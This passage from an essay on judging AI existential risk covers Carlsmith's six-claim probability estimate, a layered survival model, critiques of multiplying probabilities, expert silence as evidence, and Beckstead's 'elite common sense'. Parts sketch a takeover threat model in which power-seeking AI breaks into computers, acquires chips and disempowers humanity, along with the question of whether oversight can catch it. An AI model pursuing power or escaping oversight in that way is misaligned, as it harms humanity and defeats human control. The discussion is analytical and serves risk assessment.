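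International relations is also relevant. Rory Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, points out that states have conflicting goals and seek power, yet don't inevitably destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues reply that states hold back partly because their rivals could do them serious damage, and that people may be unable to threaten a much more powerful AI in the same way. Scholars of international relations can judge the claim about deterrence, but they have no special knowledge of how powerful AI will become.

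The same philosophers also discuss whether a public backlash could stop AI. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred had suggested that rapid automation might cause enough social unrest to prompt a ban on further research. Cappelen and colleagues answered that they knew of no good example of labor unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation, and that the Luddites had failed to stop textile machinery in England. They did mention an old New Jersey law, inspired by worries about automation, that still forbids drivers to pump their own gasoline. The three philosophers' survey is reasonable, but a labor historian would know whether they had missed better examples.

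Researchers in adjacent fields may have strong but undeveloped objections to the whole argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that criticism of the focus on existential risk sometimes gets extensive media coverage but much less attention from academics. An outsider who wants to know what political scientists think may therefore find an interview or an opinion piece but nothing he can check.

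### Carlsmith's six claims

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Open Philanthropy researcher Joseph Carlsmith divided the argument for AI catastrophe into six claims about the world by 2070. He gave each claim a probability assuming all the earlier ones were true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all the claims are true.

| Claim | Probability | Running product |
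|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that beats the best humans at powerful tasks, makes plans, and understands how it could gain power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building such AI so that it won't seek power is much harder than building AI that will, but that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
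| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith thought he should probably add a percentage point or two for disasters that didn't fit all six claims. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. His original figures are now mainly of historical interest, but they show what an outsider gains and loses by dividing a question into parts.

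He gains a list of questions for specialists. For the fifth claim, Carlsmith considers how an AI system might gain power by breaking into other computers. Its success would depend on the defenses of the time, which might also use AI, and security researchers could say a lot about that contest. Carlsmith also notes that a system might need more chips, and that a chip factory costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide. These questions are worth asking even a specialist who thinks the rest of the argument is nonsense. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) similarly restates Carlsmith's premises as separate claims and examines the evidence for some of them.

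Carlsmith also uses history to judge how well people would respond to warnings. On the hopeful side, nuclear accidents helped turn the United States away from nuclear power, fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he thinks he would have predicted in 1950, and scientists have held back from human cloning. His main discouraging example is climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. He says his account of nuclear power and cloning is only his impression, so a historian who knows nothing about AI might be able to correct the evidence behind his estimate.

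His answer becomes less stable. If each of the first five probabilities were ten points higher, the total would be 12 percent, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 1.8 percent. Evidence rarely shows whether 40 or 50 percent is the better estimate for a claim like the third, yet such small differences together change the answer nearly sevenfold. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses gave totals from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

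He gives two more reasons for doubt. The argument seems to him to describe a very specific future, and he suspects that such detailed visions usually turn out wrong. The people he talks to most about AI are also his friends and colleagues, and most of them are in his circle because they worry about it. He tried to adjust his figures for both problems but could do so only roughly.

The instability matters less than it seems to for someone deciding whether to investigate or take precautions, because a 2 percent chance of losing humanity's future would justify a great deal of work. But even at 12 percent, a person who defers to Carlsmith should believe the catastrophe probably won't happen by 2070.

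### Whether long arguments produce low numbers

Critics often object that estimates like Carlsmith's commit what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone divides an event into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies the probabilities and concludes that the event is very unlikely. People are reluctant to say they are 99 percent sure of anything, so adding steps lowers the estimate even if every step is nearly certain. Ten steps at 90 percent each multiply to about 35 percent.

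People also tend to forget that success at one step changes the odds at the next. Suppose a woman applies for a job that has four interviews, and a friend gives her an even chance of passing each. Her chance of getting the job seems to be 6 percent. But if she passes the first three, she is probably a strong candidate, and her chance of passing the fourth is much better than even. If her chances in the four rounds are 50, 70, 80 and 90 percent, her overall chance is 25 percent. The company might also hire her without holding the last interview.

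Carlsmith accepts that all three problems are real. He says his total is a lower bound because AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his claims are false. For instance, a system might seek power without having all the abilities he describes. But he points out that a shorter argument can hide how many things have to go wrong. When an event does depend on many conditions, a person who guesses the total directly may forget a few of them.

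He tried to test his answer by rearranging the argument. A version with three claims had probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again multiply to about 5 percent. He also rewrote both versions to estimate the chance that things would go well, and got about 95 percent. This is weak confirmation, since he had tried to make the figures consistent. He didn't think the exercise did much to remove bias, because he had grown so used to the six claims. A better test would give the shorter version to people who had never seen the longer one.

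### Layers of safety

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from the opposite end and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI doesn't destroy humanity because its goals prevent it.
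- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They treat these as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes a disaster has to pass through one after another. Humanity survives if any layer holds. If T, C, A and O stand for the failure of each layer in turn, the probability of destruction is:

P(destruction) = P(T) × P(C | T) × P(A | T and C) × P(O | T, C and A)

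If each of the four layers has a 50 percent chance of holding when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5 to the fourth power, or 6.25 percent. That probability rises to 66 percent if each layer has a 10 percent chance of holding, and falls to one in ten thousand if each has a 90 percent chance.

Cappelen and colleagues use this to challenge optimists. Suppose someone gives the two plateaus together an 80 percent chance of holding. To keep the probability of destruction below 5 percent, that person must also think that alignment and oversight together have at least a 75 percent chance of working. Cappelen and colleagues think that most people who dismiss the danger have never defended such confidence. The challenge is fair, but the figures are only illustrations, and the conclusion depends on which ones a reader chooses.

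The arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's, because each of his claims, if false, is also a way of surviving, but the two methods are likely to miss different things. Leonard Dung explains in his commentary *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* (2025) that a story of destruction gives a lower bound on the risk because it leaves out other routes to disaster, while a list of ways to survive gives an upper bound because it leaves out other routes to safety. His example of a missing route to safety is a world with many superhuman AI systems, none of them friendly to people, that stop one another from taking over. Adding a layer called "anything else" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios that nobody has imagined.

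Cappelen and colleagues agreed in principle that their model gives an upper bound on the risk, and were happy to add Dung's scenario as a fifth way to survive, but they doubted that they had overestimated the risk by much. They compared their list with the reasons why a friend might skip a party, such as illness, a better party or trouble with a babysitter. Such a list is never complete, but it would be odd if he stayed away for a reason not on it. This comparison assumes that we can list the likely ways to survive, which Dung doubts. People can list the likely reasons for skipping a party because they have seen many people skip parties, but nobody has seen a civilization survive the arrival of superhuman AI.

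Marco Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that some layers depend on others. People would probably use AI to help oversee AI, which only works if the overseeing AI is aligned. Suppose someone gives oversight a 50 percent chance of working without noticing that half of that chance comes from methods that need aligned AI. If alignment fails, those methods fail too, and oversight's chance of working drops to 25 percent. The probability of destruction then rises from 6.25 to 9.4 percent, an increase of half, although Grossi describes it as roughly a third. Some oversight methods also depend on a successful ban, and accounting for them in the same way raises the probability to 10.4 percent.

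The formula already includes the probability that oversight fails once alignment has failed, so Grossi's correction matters only to someone who overlooked the connection between the two failures. That would be an easy mistake if a machine-learning researcher estimated the probability for alignment and a security expert estimated the one for oversight.

Unknown ways of surviving make a much bigger difference. If a person adds "anything else" as a fifth layer and gives it an even chance of working, the probability of destruction halves to about 3 percent. If they then learn that "anything else" includes four separate ways of surviving, each with an even chance of working, the probability falls to 0.4 percent. Grossi concludes that nobody can sensibly give a number, or even a range, for the total probability without assuming something about what the list leaves out.

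He adds that trying to build one layer can weaken another. After a frightening accident, humanity might try to ban advanced AI, and research would lose its funding. If somebody built a powerful AI anyway, the methods for controlling it would be years out of date. He thinks something similar may have happened with nuclear power, where accidents discouraged research and left the world running older, less safe reactors. A model that includes only whether each layer holds leaves out this kind of harm.

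### Who joins the parts together

Somebody has to decide which parts the question has, how they depend on one another and how to combine the answers. Accident researchers come closest to doing this as their job. The Swiss cheese model comes from James Reason's work on accidents in organizations, and engineers have long studied how safeguards fail. But as Grossi notes, some accident researchers think that accidents in complex systems often happen because parts interact in unexpected ways. They see safety as a property of the whole system and think that multiplying the failure rates of separate layers can give a misleading answer.

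Karnofsky doubts that forecasting transformative AI suits an academic discipline. He thinks it is more like the work of traders, who ask whether a price will go up, or the makers of an election model such as FiveThirtyEight's, who ask who is going to win. Universities rarely reward that kind of work. Economists and political scientists study questions such as why recessions happen and how governments and citizens affect each other. He acknowledges that climate science is an academic field that invests heavily in forecasting, so a discipline can take on this kind of work, but no such discipline yet existed for AI when he wrote.

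Specialists also run into a problem when an outsider asks them for probabilities, because estimating a claim in their own field can require judgments about other fields. Carlsmith's fifth claim assumes that AI systems have already sought power and done more than a trillion dollars of damage. A political scientist who wants to estimate how governments would respond must imagine a world in which four claims from other fields have all come true. She may think that world absurd, or have no idea what else would be different in it.

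Cappelen and colleagues compare their method to Fermi estimation, which reaches a rough answer by multiplying several guesses. This works well if the errors are independent, because guesses that are too high and guesses that are too low partly cancel out. If four guesses are each typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 and their errors are independent, their product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.3. If all four are too high for the same reason, it will be wrong by a factor of about 5. A worried person who supplies every number is likely to make the same kind of mistake each time. Separate specialists would avoid some of that shared error but would be more likely to overlook connections between the parts, as in Grossi's example.

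Researchers could test whether dividing up a question helps by trying it on questions whose answers can be checked. They could ask some forecasters for the probability of an event within the next year, ask others for the probabilities of its parts, and see which group was more accurate, as forecasting tournaments already do with rival forecasts. If the second group did better, that would be a reason to trust the method, although events that happen within a year may be easier to divide up than a catastrophe that has never happened.

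Dung proposes a test that doesn't require waiting. If a lower bound on the risk is higher than an upper bound for the same event and period, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. Carlsmith's and Cappelen and colleagues' figures don't really conflict in this way, because they describe different events. Carlsmith's revised figure, a lower bound of more than 10 percent, is for the permanent disempowerment of humanity by 2070. Cappelen and colleagues get a lower figure, 6.25 percent, by assuming even chances as an illustration. They look thousands of years ahead and exclude futures in which AI holds political control but leaves people a good deal of personal freedom.

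Even without a reliable total, dividing up the question shows that a single adjacent field could come close to refuting this argument for AI catastrophe but couldn't prove it alone. If security researchers established that AI that had caused a trillion dollars of damage had only a 1 percent chance of going on to take permanent control, Carlsmith's original total would fall from 5 percent to about 0.13 percent. If they established that it was certain to take control, the total would rise only to about 13 percent, because the argument's other claims would still be in doubt.

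## The reply that expert silence is evidence against the claim

Specialists who could judge part of a question that no expert community owns often say nothing about the whole. People who think that deferring to experts fails when experts aren't rewarded for answering treat this silence as no evidence either way. Their critics reply that silence about a claim is evidence against it, because someone qualified would probably have spoken up if the claim were true.

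The reply is most persuasive when the claim would matter enormously if it were true. Many able people look for important problems, and universities, armies, insurers and charities employ many of them. A scientist who showed that some technology threatened humanity would become famous even if the subject lay outside her field. If a thousand such people each had a 1 in 300 chance of noticing a real danger and saying so, the chance that none of them would do so would be less than 4 percent.

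That calculation assumes their chances are independent. If most of them think the subject is science fiction, they will pass over it for the same reason, and the silence of a thousand people may be hardly better evidence than the silence of ten. The silence is also rarely complete. A few people, Yudkowsky among them, were warning about AI well before 2015, so a critic has to estimate how many people a real danger would have drawn and explain why the actual number was too small. The few who spoke up don't prove much either, since in a large population almost any claim will have some able people who believe it.

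### Goldberg's five conditions

People use silence as evidence every day, reasoning as in the title of the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Nikolaj Pedersen and Jesper Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, credit Goldberg with the first systematic account of when this inference is reliable.

*How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* explains his account with an invented example. Victoria, who works in Manhattan, overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She has seen nothing about it in the news, so she concludes that it isn't true. Goldberg sets five conditions on her inference:

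1. There is a source that tends to report such things, such as the *New York Times*.
2. The source reliably uncovers and publishes information on the subject.
3. Enough time has passed. Victoria might expect to see a declaration of war on the newspaper's website within an hour.
4. She has come across no report of it.
5. She would have come across a report if there were one. A broken internet connection would spoil the inference.

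If all five hold and her belief is true, then, barring certain flukes, she knows that Canada has not declared war. Goldberg tests separately whether her belief is justified, by asking whether she has a good sense of how news is found and passed on where she lives. She could pass this test and still be unlucky, for instance if the newspaper happened to be unable to report on wars during that hour.

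An unowned question fails the first condition almost by definition, because no community takes responsibility for reporting on it. Adjacent fields can partly fill the gap, but only for things their members would notice in their ordinary work. A critic might answer that if the danger were real, a field would have formed to study it. That inference has trouble meeting the third condition, because fields can take a long time to form. Climate scientists needed most of a century to begin reaching a consensus, so the lack of one in 1930 was poor evidence that the climate was safe.

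The second condition can fail even when many people know the truth. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences* also describes a fictional white factory worker, Jim, in Detroit in the mid-1980s. A colleague tells him that the police keep stopping Black drivers in the colleague's neighborhood for no good reason. Jim doesn't believe it, because he thinks he would have read about it in the *Detroit Free Press*. The colleague is right, and the drivers know it from experience. But prejudice makes newspapers less likely to report what the drivers know, and in a divided society the reports that do appear are less likely to reach people like Jim.

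Jim's newspaper might still be reliable about whether a baseball team had moved to another state. A reader therefore has to judge coverage separately for each subject. Coverage is the probability that a community would have noticed and reported a truth of a given kind. AI researchers who would quickly expose a faulty algorithm might have much lower coverage of a danger decades away.

### How much silence proves

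If finding a sign would raise a person's belief in a claim, looking for it and not finding it must lower that belief. Yudkowsky explains why in a passage that Econlib reprinted. The person's belief before looking is an average of what it would be after finding the sign and after not finding it, weighted by how likely each result is. The popular slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore wrong. Donald Rumsfeld, then the American defense secretary, used it against critics of the Iraq war who pointed to the lack of evidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Pedersen and Kallestrup are inclined to think he was wrong to do so.

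It may lower it by very little. The philosopher Elliott Sober worked through the point in a 2009 article that used fossils as its main example. If two living species share an ancestor, somebody might dig up a fossil halfway between them, and such a fossil would be good evidence of common ancestry. Failing to find one is evidence against common ancestry, but it is weak evidence, because so few animals leave fossils that people would probably find nothing in either case. Sober measures the strength of such evidence by its likelihood ratio. Applied to experts' silence, this gives:

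odds after silence = odds before × P(silence | claim true) / P(silence | claim false)

Suppose someone gives a claim a 20 percent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. With high coverage, experts would stay silent about a true claim only 10 percent of the time and about a false one 95 percent of the time. The other 5 percent allows for false reports, such as the obituary of the elder George Bush that the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published online in December 2012, while he was still alive. If experts are silent, the odds fall to 1/4 × 0.10/0.95, or about 0.026, and the probability falls to about 2.6 percent.

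With low coverage, experts might stay silent 95 percent of the time if the claim is true and 98 percent of the time if it is false. Their silence then lowers belief in the claim only from 20 percent to 19.5 percent.

| | Silence if true | Silence if false | Belief after silence | Belief after experts endorse the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High coverage | 10% | 95% | 2.6% | 82% |
| Low coverage | 95% | 98% | 19.5% | 38% |

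The last column corresponds to finding a fossil. Even when coverage is low, experts who speak up can change belief a lot, though their silence hardly changes it.

Both sides can accept this arithmetic but disagree about how high coverage is. Pedersen and Kallestrup describe the favorable extreme, in which a source provides evidence for nearly all the truths in its domain and hardly any of the falsehoods. In that case, lacking good enough evidence to believe a claim is itself good enough reason to disbelieve it. At the other extreme, an outsider can ignore silence without much loss. Someone who can't tell which case applies, and gives each an even chance, should lower his belief from 20 percent to about 12 percent. An outsider therefore needs good reason to think coverage is low before dismissing the experts' silence, not merely doubt that they would have spoken up.

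Expert silence is also stronger evidence the longer it lasts. Suppose experts have a 10 percent chance each year of discovering and reporting a real danger, and a 5 percent chance overall of raising a false alarm if there is none. One year of silence lowers a 20 percent belief in the danger to 19 percent, and twenty years lower it to 3 percent.

Coverage can also be lower than it looks, because a discovery reaches the outsider only if several steps succeed. Pedersen and Kallestrup agree with the philosopher Axel Gelfert that evidence has to spread beyond the source that first picks it up. A global news agency, for example, relies on reporters in the field, and national agencies rely on the global one. Someone has to notice a danger, decide to write about it, find a publisher and reach the outsider. If each of these four steps has an 80 percent chance of success, coverage is only 41 percent.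 With the same 5 percent chance of a false alarm, silence would then lower belief from 20 percent to about 13.

### Three kinds of silence

Experts may be silent because they never thought of a claim, because they considered it and dismissed it privately, or because they believed it and kept quiet. An outsider who knows only that nobody has published on the claim can't tell which of these is true. The figures below are invented and again start from a belief of 20 percent.

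| What the experts did | Chance if true | Chance if false | Belief after learning this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never thought of it | 40% | 45% | 18% |
| Considered it and dismissed it privately | 25% | 48% | 12% |
| Believed it and kept quiet | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| Spoke out | 15% | 2% | 65% |

On these figures, someone who knows only that the experts have said nothing should lower his belief to about 18 percent. Learning why they have said nothing could then raise or lower it by much more.

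If experts are silent because none of them thought of the claim, their silence counts against it only to the extent that they would have noticed if it were true. Astronomers would have noticed a second large moon orbiting Earth without looking for one, so their silence rules one out. People could much more easily overlook a danger from machines that nobody has built.

Expert silence best supports the critics when experts have privately dismissed the claim, but how much it supports them depends on how carefully those experts thought. A researcher who spent a month on the claim and found a serious flaw has good evidence against it, even if they never published it. One who rejected it in ten seconds because it sounded like a film plot would probably have done the same if it were true. An outsider can often find out how carefully an expert considered the claim by asking, since someone who has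 found a serious flaw can usually describe it.

If experts believe the claim but keep quiet, an outsider who treats their silence as evidence against it is counting supporters as opponents. This does happen, because researchers can have professional reasons to avoid a subject. But anyone with an unpopular theory can say that the experts secretly agree with him. He needs something like an anonymous survey to show it. Until he has such evidence, he should give the possibility no more weight than he would if he disliked the theory.

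### The missing critics

If nobody is paid to confirm or rebut an unowned claim, the lack of a refutation is only weak evidence for it, though its defenders sometimes cite it. A specialist who spends six months finding the mistake in an obscure warning will get little credit from colleagues who never took the warning seriously. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that someone will find and publish a fatal flaw if the claim has one, and no chance that a true claim will be convincingly refuted. Going unrefuted then raises the probability that the claim is true from 20 percent to only 20.8 percent. Anyone who dismisses the experts' silence because few of them have examined the claim has to give the lack of refutations little weight too.

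A recent extension of Goldberg's idea has the same problem. In *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2026) thinks that laypeople who come across an objection to something experts believe can often dismiss it by reasoning that "if that were a good objection, it would have been appropriately addressed by now." To do so, they must be justified in believing that experts address the objections worth addressing, that a good enough objection would change expert opinion, and that news of the change would have reached them.

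Levy accepts that the last of these often fails for obscure subjects. If a video claimed that the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini happened around 2500 BCE, about 900 years earlier than scientists had thought, most viewers couldn't dismiss it on these grounds, because the press might not report a change of opinion about an ancient volcano. He thinks the inference still works for the broad outlines of beliefs that are central to public policy, so it protects people where it matters. This defence doesn't cover an unowned warning of catastrophe well, because such a warning can matter a great deal before it has any place in public policy, and it has no expert community to sort the good objections from the bad.

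Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, has raised a related doubt about AI risk. A small and intelligent community has put a great deal of effort into producing arguments that AI could destroy humanity, and no community has put the same effort into looking for counterarguments. The arguments a newcomer meets are therefore a selected sample. Sober's article discusses an old example of the same effect, in which a fishing net has holes too wide to hold small fish, so every fish caught is large, whatever the mix of sizes in the lake.

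Suppose fifty people look for arguments that AI is dangerous, two look for arguments that it is safe, and each finds one plausible argument a year whether or not AI is dangerous. A newcomer will meet twenty-five times as many arguments for danger, but the ratio is not evidence that AI is dangerous. The arguments may still be good, and the newcomer can judge each on its merits. But the best of fifty attempts will usually be more impressive than the best of two, so the newcomer should also ask whether clever people working that hard could have found an equally persuasive argument for a false conclusion.

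Karnofsky hoped that publicity would solve this problem by attracting critics. Thorstad, Dung and Grossi have since published objections to arguments for AI catastrophe or to ways of estimating its probability. But AI itself became much more prominent over the same years, so it is hard to know how many critics would have come forward without publicity for the hypothesis.

Publicity also attracts supporters. If it brings in ten new supporters for each new critic, readers will see more objections than before, but the selection that worries Sempere will continue. Some supporters will build careers on the hypothesis, which gives them a reason to resist the critics. If the hypothesis is false, many people will have come to believe it before anyone finds the flaw.

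Outsiders also have to recognize a good objection. Hrishikesh Joshi argued in 2025 that laypeople can trust experts only if the experts answer even bad objections, since laypeople can't tell which objections are bad. Levy replies that people who can't tell good objections from bad ones can't tell good answers from bad ones either. If he is right, a public debate about an unowned question may leave many readers no better able to judge who won.

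Paying critics, as Karnofsky's organization did, is more direct than waiting for publicity to attract them. Suppose a fee raised the chance of finding a fatal flaw, if one exists, from 5 percent to 60 percent. If the search found none, belief in the claim would rise from 20 percent to 38 percent, compared with 20.8 percent without the fee. The wager that Lewis credits to Stafforini has an advantage because the expert is paid whether or not the argument persuades her, and a skeptic can help choose her.

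## The proposal to defer to well-informed people in general

Paying a specialist to check an argument works only if somebody knows which specialist to pay. In *Common sense as a prior*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) recommends that a person believe, on any subject, what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had that person's evidence and were trying to be accurate. He calls the combined reasoning standards of such people elite common sense.

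A prior is what someone believes before considering a particular piece of evidence. Beckstead uses elite common sense as a prior in two senses. First, a person who knows nothing unusual about a question should start with the opinions that trustworthy people hold. Second, when he learns something they don't know, he should change his mind as much as they would think right, which may be less than he himself thinks right.

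Beckstead expects trustworthy people to defer to physicists about physics and to doctors about medicine, to give partial weight to economists and psychologists, and to give less to sociologists and philosophers. If a question has no plausible experts, he can still defer to the judgment of the trustworthy people themselves.

Beckstead's proposal differs from following the majority because it counts a select group instead of everyone, and gives more weight to how its members reason than to what they currently believe. Economists, for example, strongly favor cheap index funds, but the biggest mutual funds are not the cheapest. Beckstead thinks most trustworthy people who invest in other ways haven't heard the case for index funds, and he says some of them switched when he explained it. Someone who knows the case can therefore follow elite common sense while disagreeing with how most of the elite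 now invest.

### Choosing the group

Beckstead looks for signs of trustworthiness that many people would accept, such as academic or business success, a high IQ, or success in any very competitive field that rewards good predictions and decisions. He is wary of relying on people just because they impress him, since they probably share his blind spots. He sees this danger in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, and on the internet forum LessWrong. Both had many members who worried about AI. He suspects that the elite would take these communities more seriously if it knew more about them, but not seriously enough to justify high confidence in their more unusual views.

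A person also has to be able to find out what the group thinks. Beckstead considers the 20 smartest people he has met, but they are too few and too much like him. He also considers a mixture of a hundred heavily cited academics, a hundred respected business people and a hundred heads of state. They would be more diverse, but he hasn't dealt with them enough to know what they would think. As a rough guide, he suggests the top 10 percent of people with an Ivy League education or its equivalent.

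He says the choice usually makes little difference, partly because most people would defer to others more trustworthy than themselves. In one commenter's example about lung disease, most people would recommend a doctor, most doctors would recommend a specialist, and the specialist would name the leaders of the field. When no expert community owns the question, there is no such chain to follow, so it matters more whom a person asks first.

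The result also depends on how Beckstead combines the group's opinions. If 99 people put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent and one person puts it at 90 percent, the median is 0.1 percent but the average is about 1 percent. Beckstead has no settled method, but he suspects that a plain average gives cranks too much weight, and he would remove or discount some outliers. A commenter thought this was conformity and wanted people to investigate such disagreements urgently. Beckstead agreed that investigating could matter more than getting the immediate answer right. People who warn early of a catastrophe are almost always outliers, so a rule that discounts outliers will discount true warnings as well as false ones.

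### Estimating what the group would think

After choosing a group, a person tries to find out what its members believe, lists the information and analysis he can add, and asks what they would make of it. Beckstead endorsed a commenter's example of how to do this. Someone knows a theoretical argument for an economic policy that few of the elite have considered, and he knows of no argument against it. He explains the argument to as representative a sample of the elite as he can find. If the vast majority quickly become fairly confident that the policy is right, he should too.

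Beckstead gives people's conclusions somewhat more weight than their stated reasons, because people can be right without knowing why. In Java, for example, villagers treated night blindness by dripping the juice of lamb's liver into children's eyes. Researchers saw that the children then ate the rest of the liver, which is rich in vitamin A and so prevents the condition. The villagers didn't count the meal as part of the cure, so anyone who judged the treatment by their explanation would have rejected it even though it worked.

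For a similar reason, he distinguishes convincing people from beating them in an argument. The world's smartest creationist could easily beat an ordinary high school student in a debate about evolution, but the student should hardly change his mind, since he knows that other people could have beaten the creationist. The same problem weakens the test in the economic example. Listeners who hear only one side may not know the reply, and there are few critics to supply one when no expert community owns the question.

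### When a person may disagree

Beckstead admits that elite common sense is often wrong, but he claims it is more reliable than the personal standards of the vast majority of individuals. Like Lewis, he wants people who reject a common opinion to show how they are better, and finds that they rarely do so in detail.

A person may disagree with the group if its members would agree with him after seeing his evidence. Beckstead thinks his framework is weakest where a person who ignores the group could gain a lot, would risk little, and will find out reasonably soon whether he was right. He gives unusual business ideas and scientific hypotheses as examples, and he allows people to bet on a few of these even when they can't convince others. Warnings of catastrophe fit this exception badly because it may take decades to learn whether they were right, though investigating one often fits.

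### Whether the prior is also the verdict

In his long comments on the essay, Yudkowsky was comfortable with elite opinion as a starting point, but complained that much of the essay seemed to treat it as a conclusion that evidence could not overturn. Beckstead replied that evidence could overturn it, but that the group's standards determined how strong the evidence was. Suppose the group gives a claim odds of 1 to 100, and someone makes an observation that he thinks is 100 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. By his own standards, the claim now has an even chance. But if the group would consider the observation only five times more probable, the odds are 1 to 20, and he should give the claim a probability of about 5 percent.

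They tested this on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, according to which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. Yudkowsky thought elite opinion might put the chance of there being only one world at about 40 percent, and that the arguments should reduce this to below 1 percent, which requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 66. Beckstead started from a survey in which 18 percent of 33 physicists at a meeting favored many worlds. He thought the arguments, together with the opinions of people who impressed him, favored many worlds by between 5 to 1 and 30 to 1, which gave him a probability of 50 to 85 percent.

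Yudkowsky said that he was essentially content with this calculation but still unsure about the essay's advice. Beckstead wasn't sure that his framework supported the calculation, and he said he wouldn't be surprised if it implied that he should stay close to the physicists' original distribution. The framework may therefore allow anything from about 18 to 85 percent on a question that experts had debated for decades. It would probably constrain people even less on a question that few of the elite had discussed.

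### Choosing the group to fit the answer

Another dispute began with an example from Wei Dai, a fellow commenter. As he understood the story, the companies behind Blu-ray discs paid a reputable cryptography firm several million dollars for a copy-protection system. One analyst expected the system to last ten years, but somebody broke it a month after the first discs that used it came out. Dai thought most cryptographers privately considered such systems hopeless. The firm selling the system had no reason to say so, and other consultants may have been too embarrassed to admit that somebody else could probably break what they couldn't.

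Beckstead answered that the executives lacked the opinions of the relevant experts but could still have consulted sensible people in general. Yudkowsky worried that this changed the procedure after the fact, because the executives had asked specialists, gotten a bad answer, and were only then told they should have asked someone else. Beckstead replied that his essay had always defined the group as generally trustworthy people, and he allowed that such people might have gotten this case wrong too. That is a fair defense against the charge of changing the rule, but it doesn't make the rule more useful, because, as Dai observed, sensible people would probably have told the executives to hire consultants.

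Yudkowsky then imagined asking only physicists who accept many worlds about the danger from AI. He might consider them an obviously better group, since he thinks they have already shown good judgment on a hard question, but someone else might see them as a hand-picked set of gullible physicists. Beckstead said that selecting them would break his rules, because believing in many worlds is not a widely accepted sign of trustworthiness, and that people should choose their signs in advance and keep to them. Yudkowsky thought it would be more honest to tell people to make their best guess about whom to trust and to treat that guess as open to dispute.

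Beckstead's own discussion of religion lends Yudkowsky some support. Most people believe in some higher power, but Beckstead thinks his framework doesn't recommend believing in God, partly because only 7 percent of respondents in a 1998 survey of the National Academy of Sciences said they did. Yudkowsky asked who had decided that scientists were the best-informed people on the subject, when a person on the street might name theologians or the Catholic Church. Beckstead gave several other reasons but conceded that they felt uncomfortably close to "lousy contrarian excuses."

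Choosing signs in advance prevents a person from adjusting the group until it agrees with him, but he still has to decide which signs to use. In 2013, someone who wanted an outside opinion on AI catastrophe could reasonably have asked eminent computer scientists, successful technology investors or national security officials. If those groups disagreed, his conclusion would have depended on which group he chose, and the framework gives only loose guidance on that choice.

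### Questions the group has never considered

Another commenter found the framework hard to apply when respected people "mostly just giggle at a claim" and won't discuss the reasons for or against it. One reply was that such people may have no use for the answer, because they don't care about the outcome, see nothing they would do differently if the claim were true, or haven't been shown a promising way to learn more. If so, an outsider can learn almost nothing from their laughter, just as with an expert's hasty dismissal.

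Beckstead's own advice supports the same conclusion. He gives common sense more weight when people are trying to be accurate, and he expects them to try harder when a mistake would soon hurt them. Carl Shulman objected that Beckstead mainly wanted to use the framework for charity and long-term policy, where people suffer little for being wrong. Beckstead accepted that this counted against it, but replied that the wide support for GiveWell's research suggests thoughtful people can agree about how to do good. However, GiveWell can cite trials of existing programs, which isn't possible for questions about human extinction.

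The outsider may be just as careless, so Beckstead would want evidence that other people could recognize that the outsider is serious. Yudkowsky proposed a weaker test than convincing most of the elite. He thought a good new idea should convince at least some physicists, and that it would be "a grave warning sign" if he could persuade none of them about AI. He acknowledged that passing this test proves little, because bad ideas convince a few physicists too.

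Even people who consider a new argument may take years to accept it. A commenter suggested that someone with such an argument needn't wait for them. That person could check whether sensible people found the argument at all plausible, change their belief slightly, and act if there was much to gain and little to lose. Beckstead agreed. This works for an individual, but a society that acts only once its leading people are convinced may act too late. Karnofsky saw the same risk in waiting for expert consensus. Yudkowsky made fun of the hope that people who reasoned carelessly about AI while it seemed far away would suddenly raise their standards as the danger approached.

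Beckstead thought that trustworthy people generally join good social movements earlier than the public does. Yudkowsky suspected that Beckstead was identifying the trustworthy people with hindsight. He asked for a prediction that LessWrong's readers would find bold and that would soon prove true or false, but Beckstead couldn't think of a very good one.

### Forecasters as a measurable version

Researchers can test general good judgment more directly by asking people to predict many events and scoring their predictions. Superforecasters have predicted events with unusual accuracy over short periods, often on subjects they have no special training in. Their record is the kind of clear sign that Beckstead asks for, and it doesn't depend on their reaching any particular conclusion.

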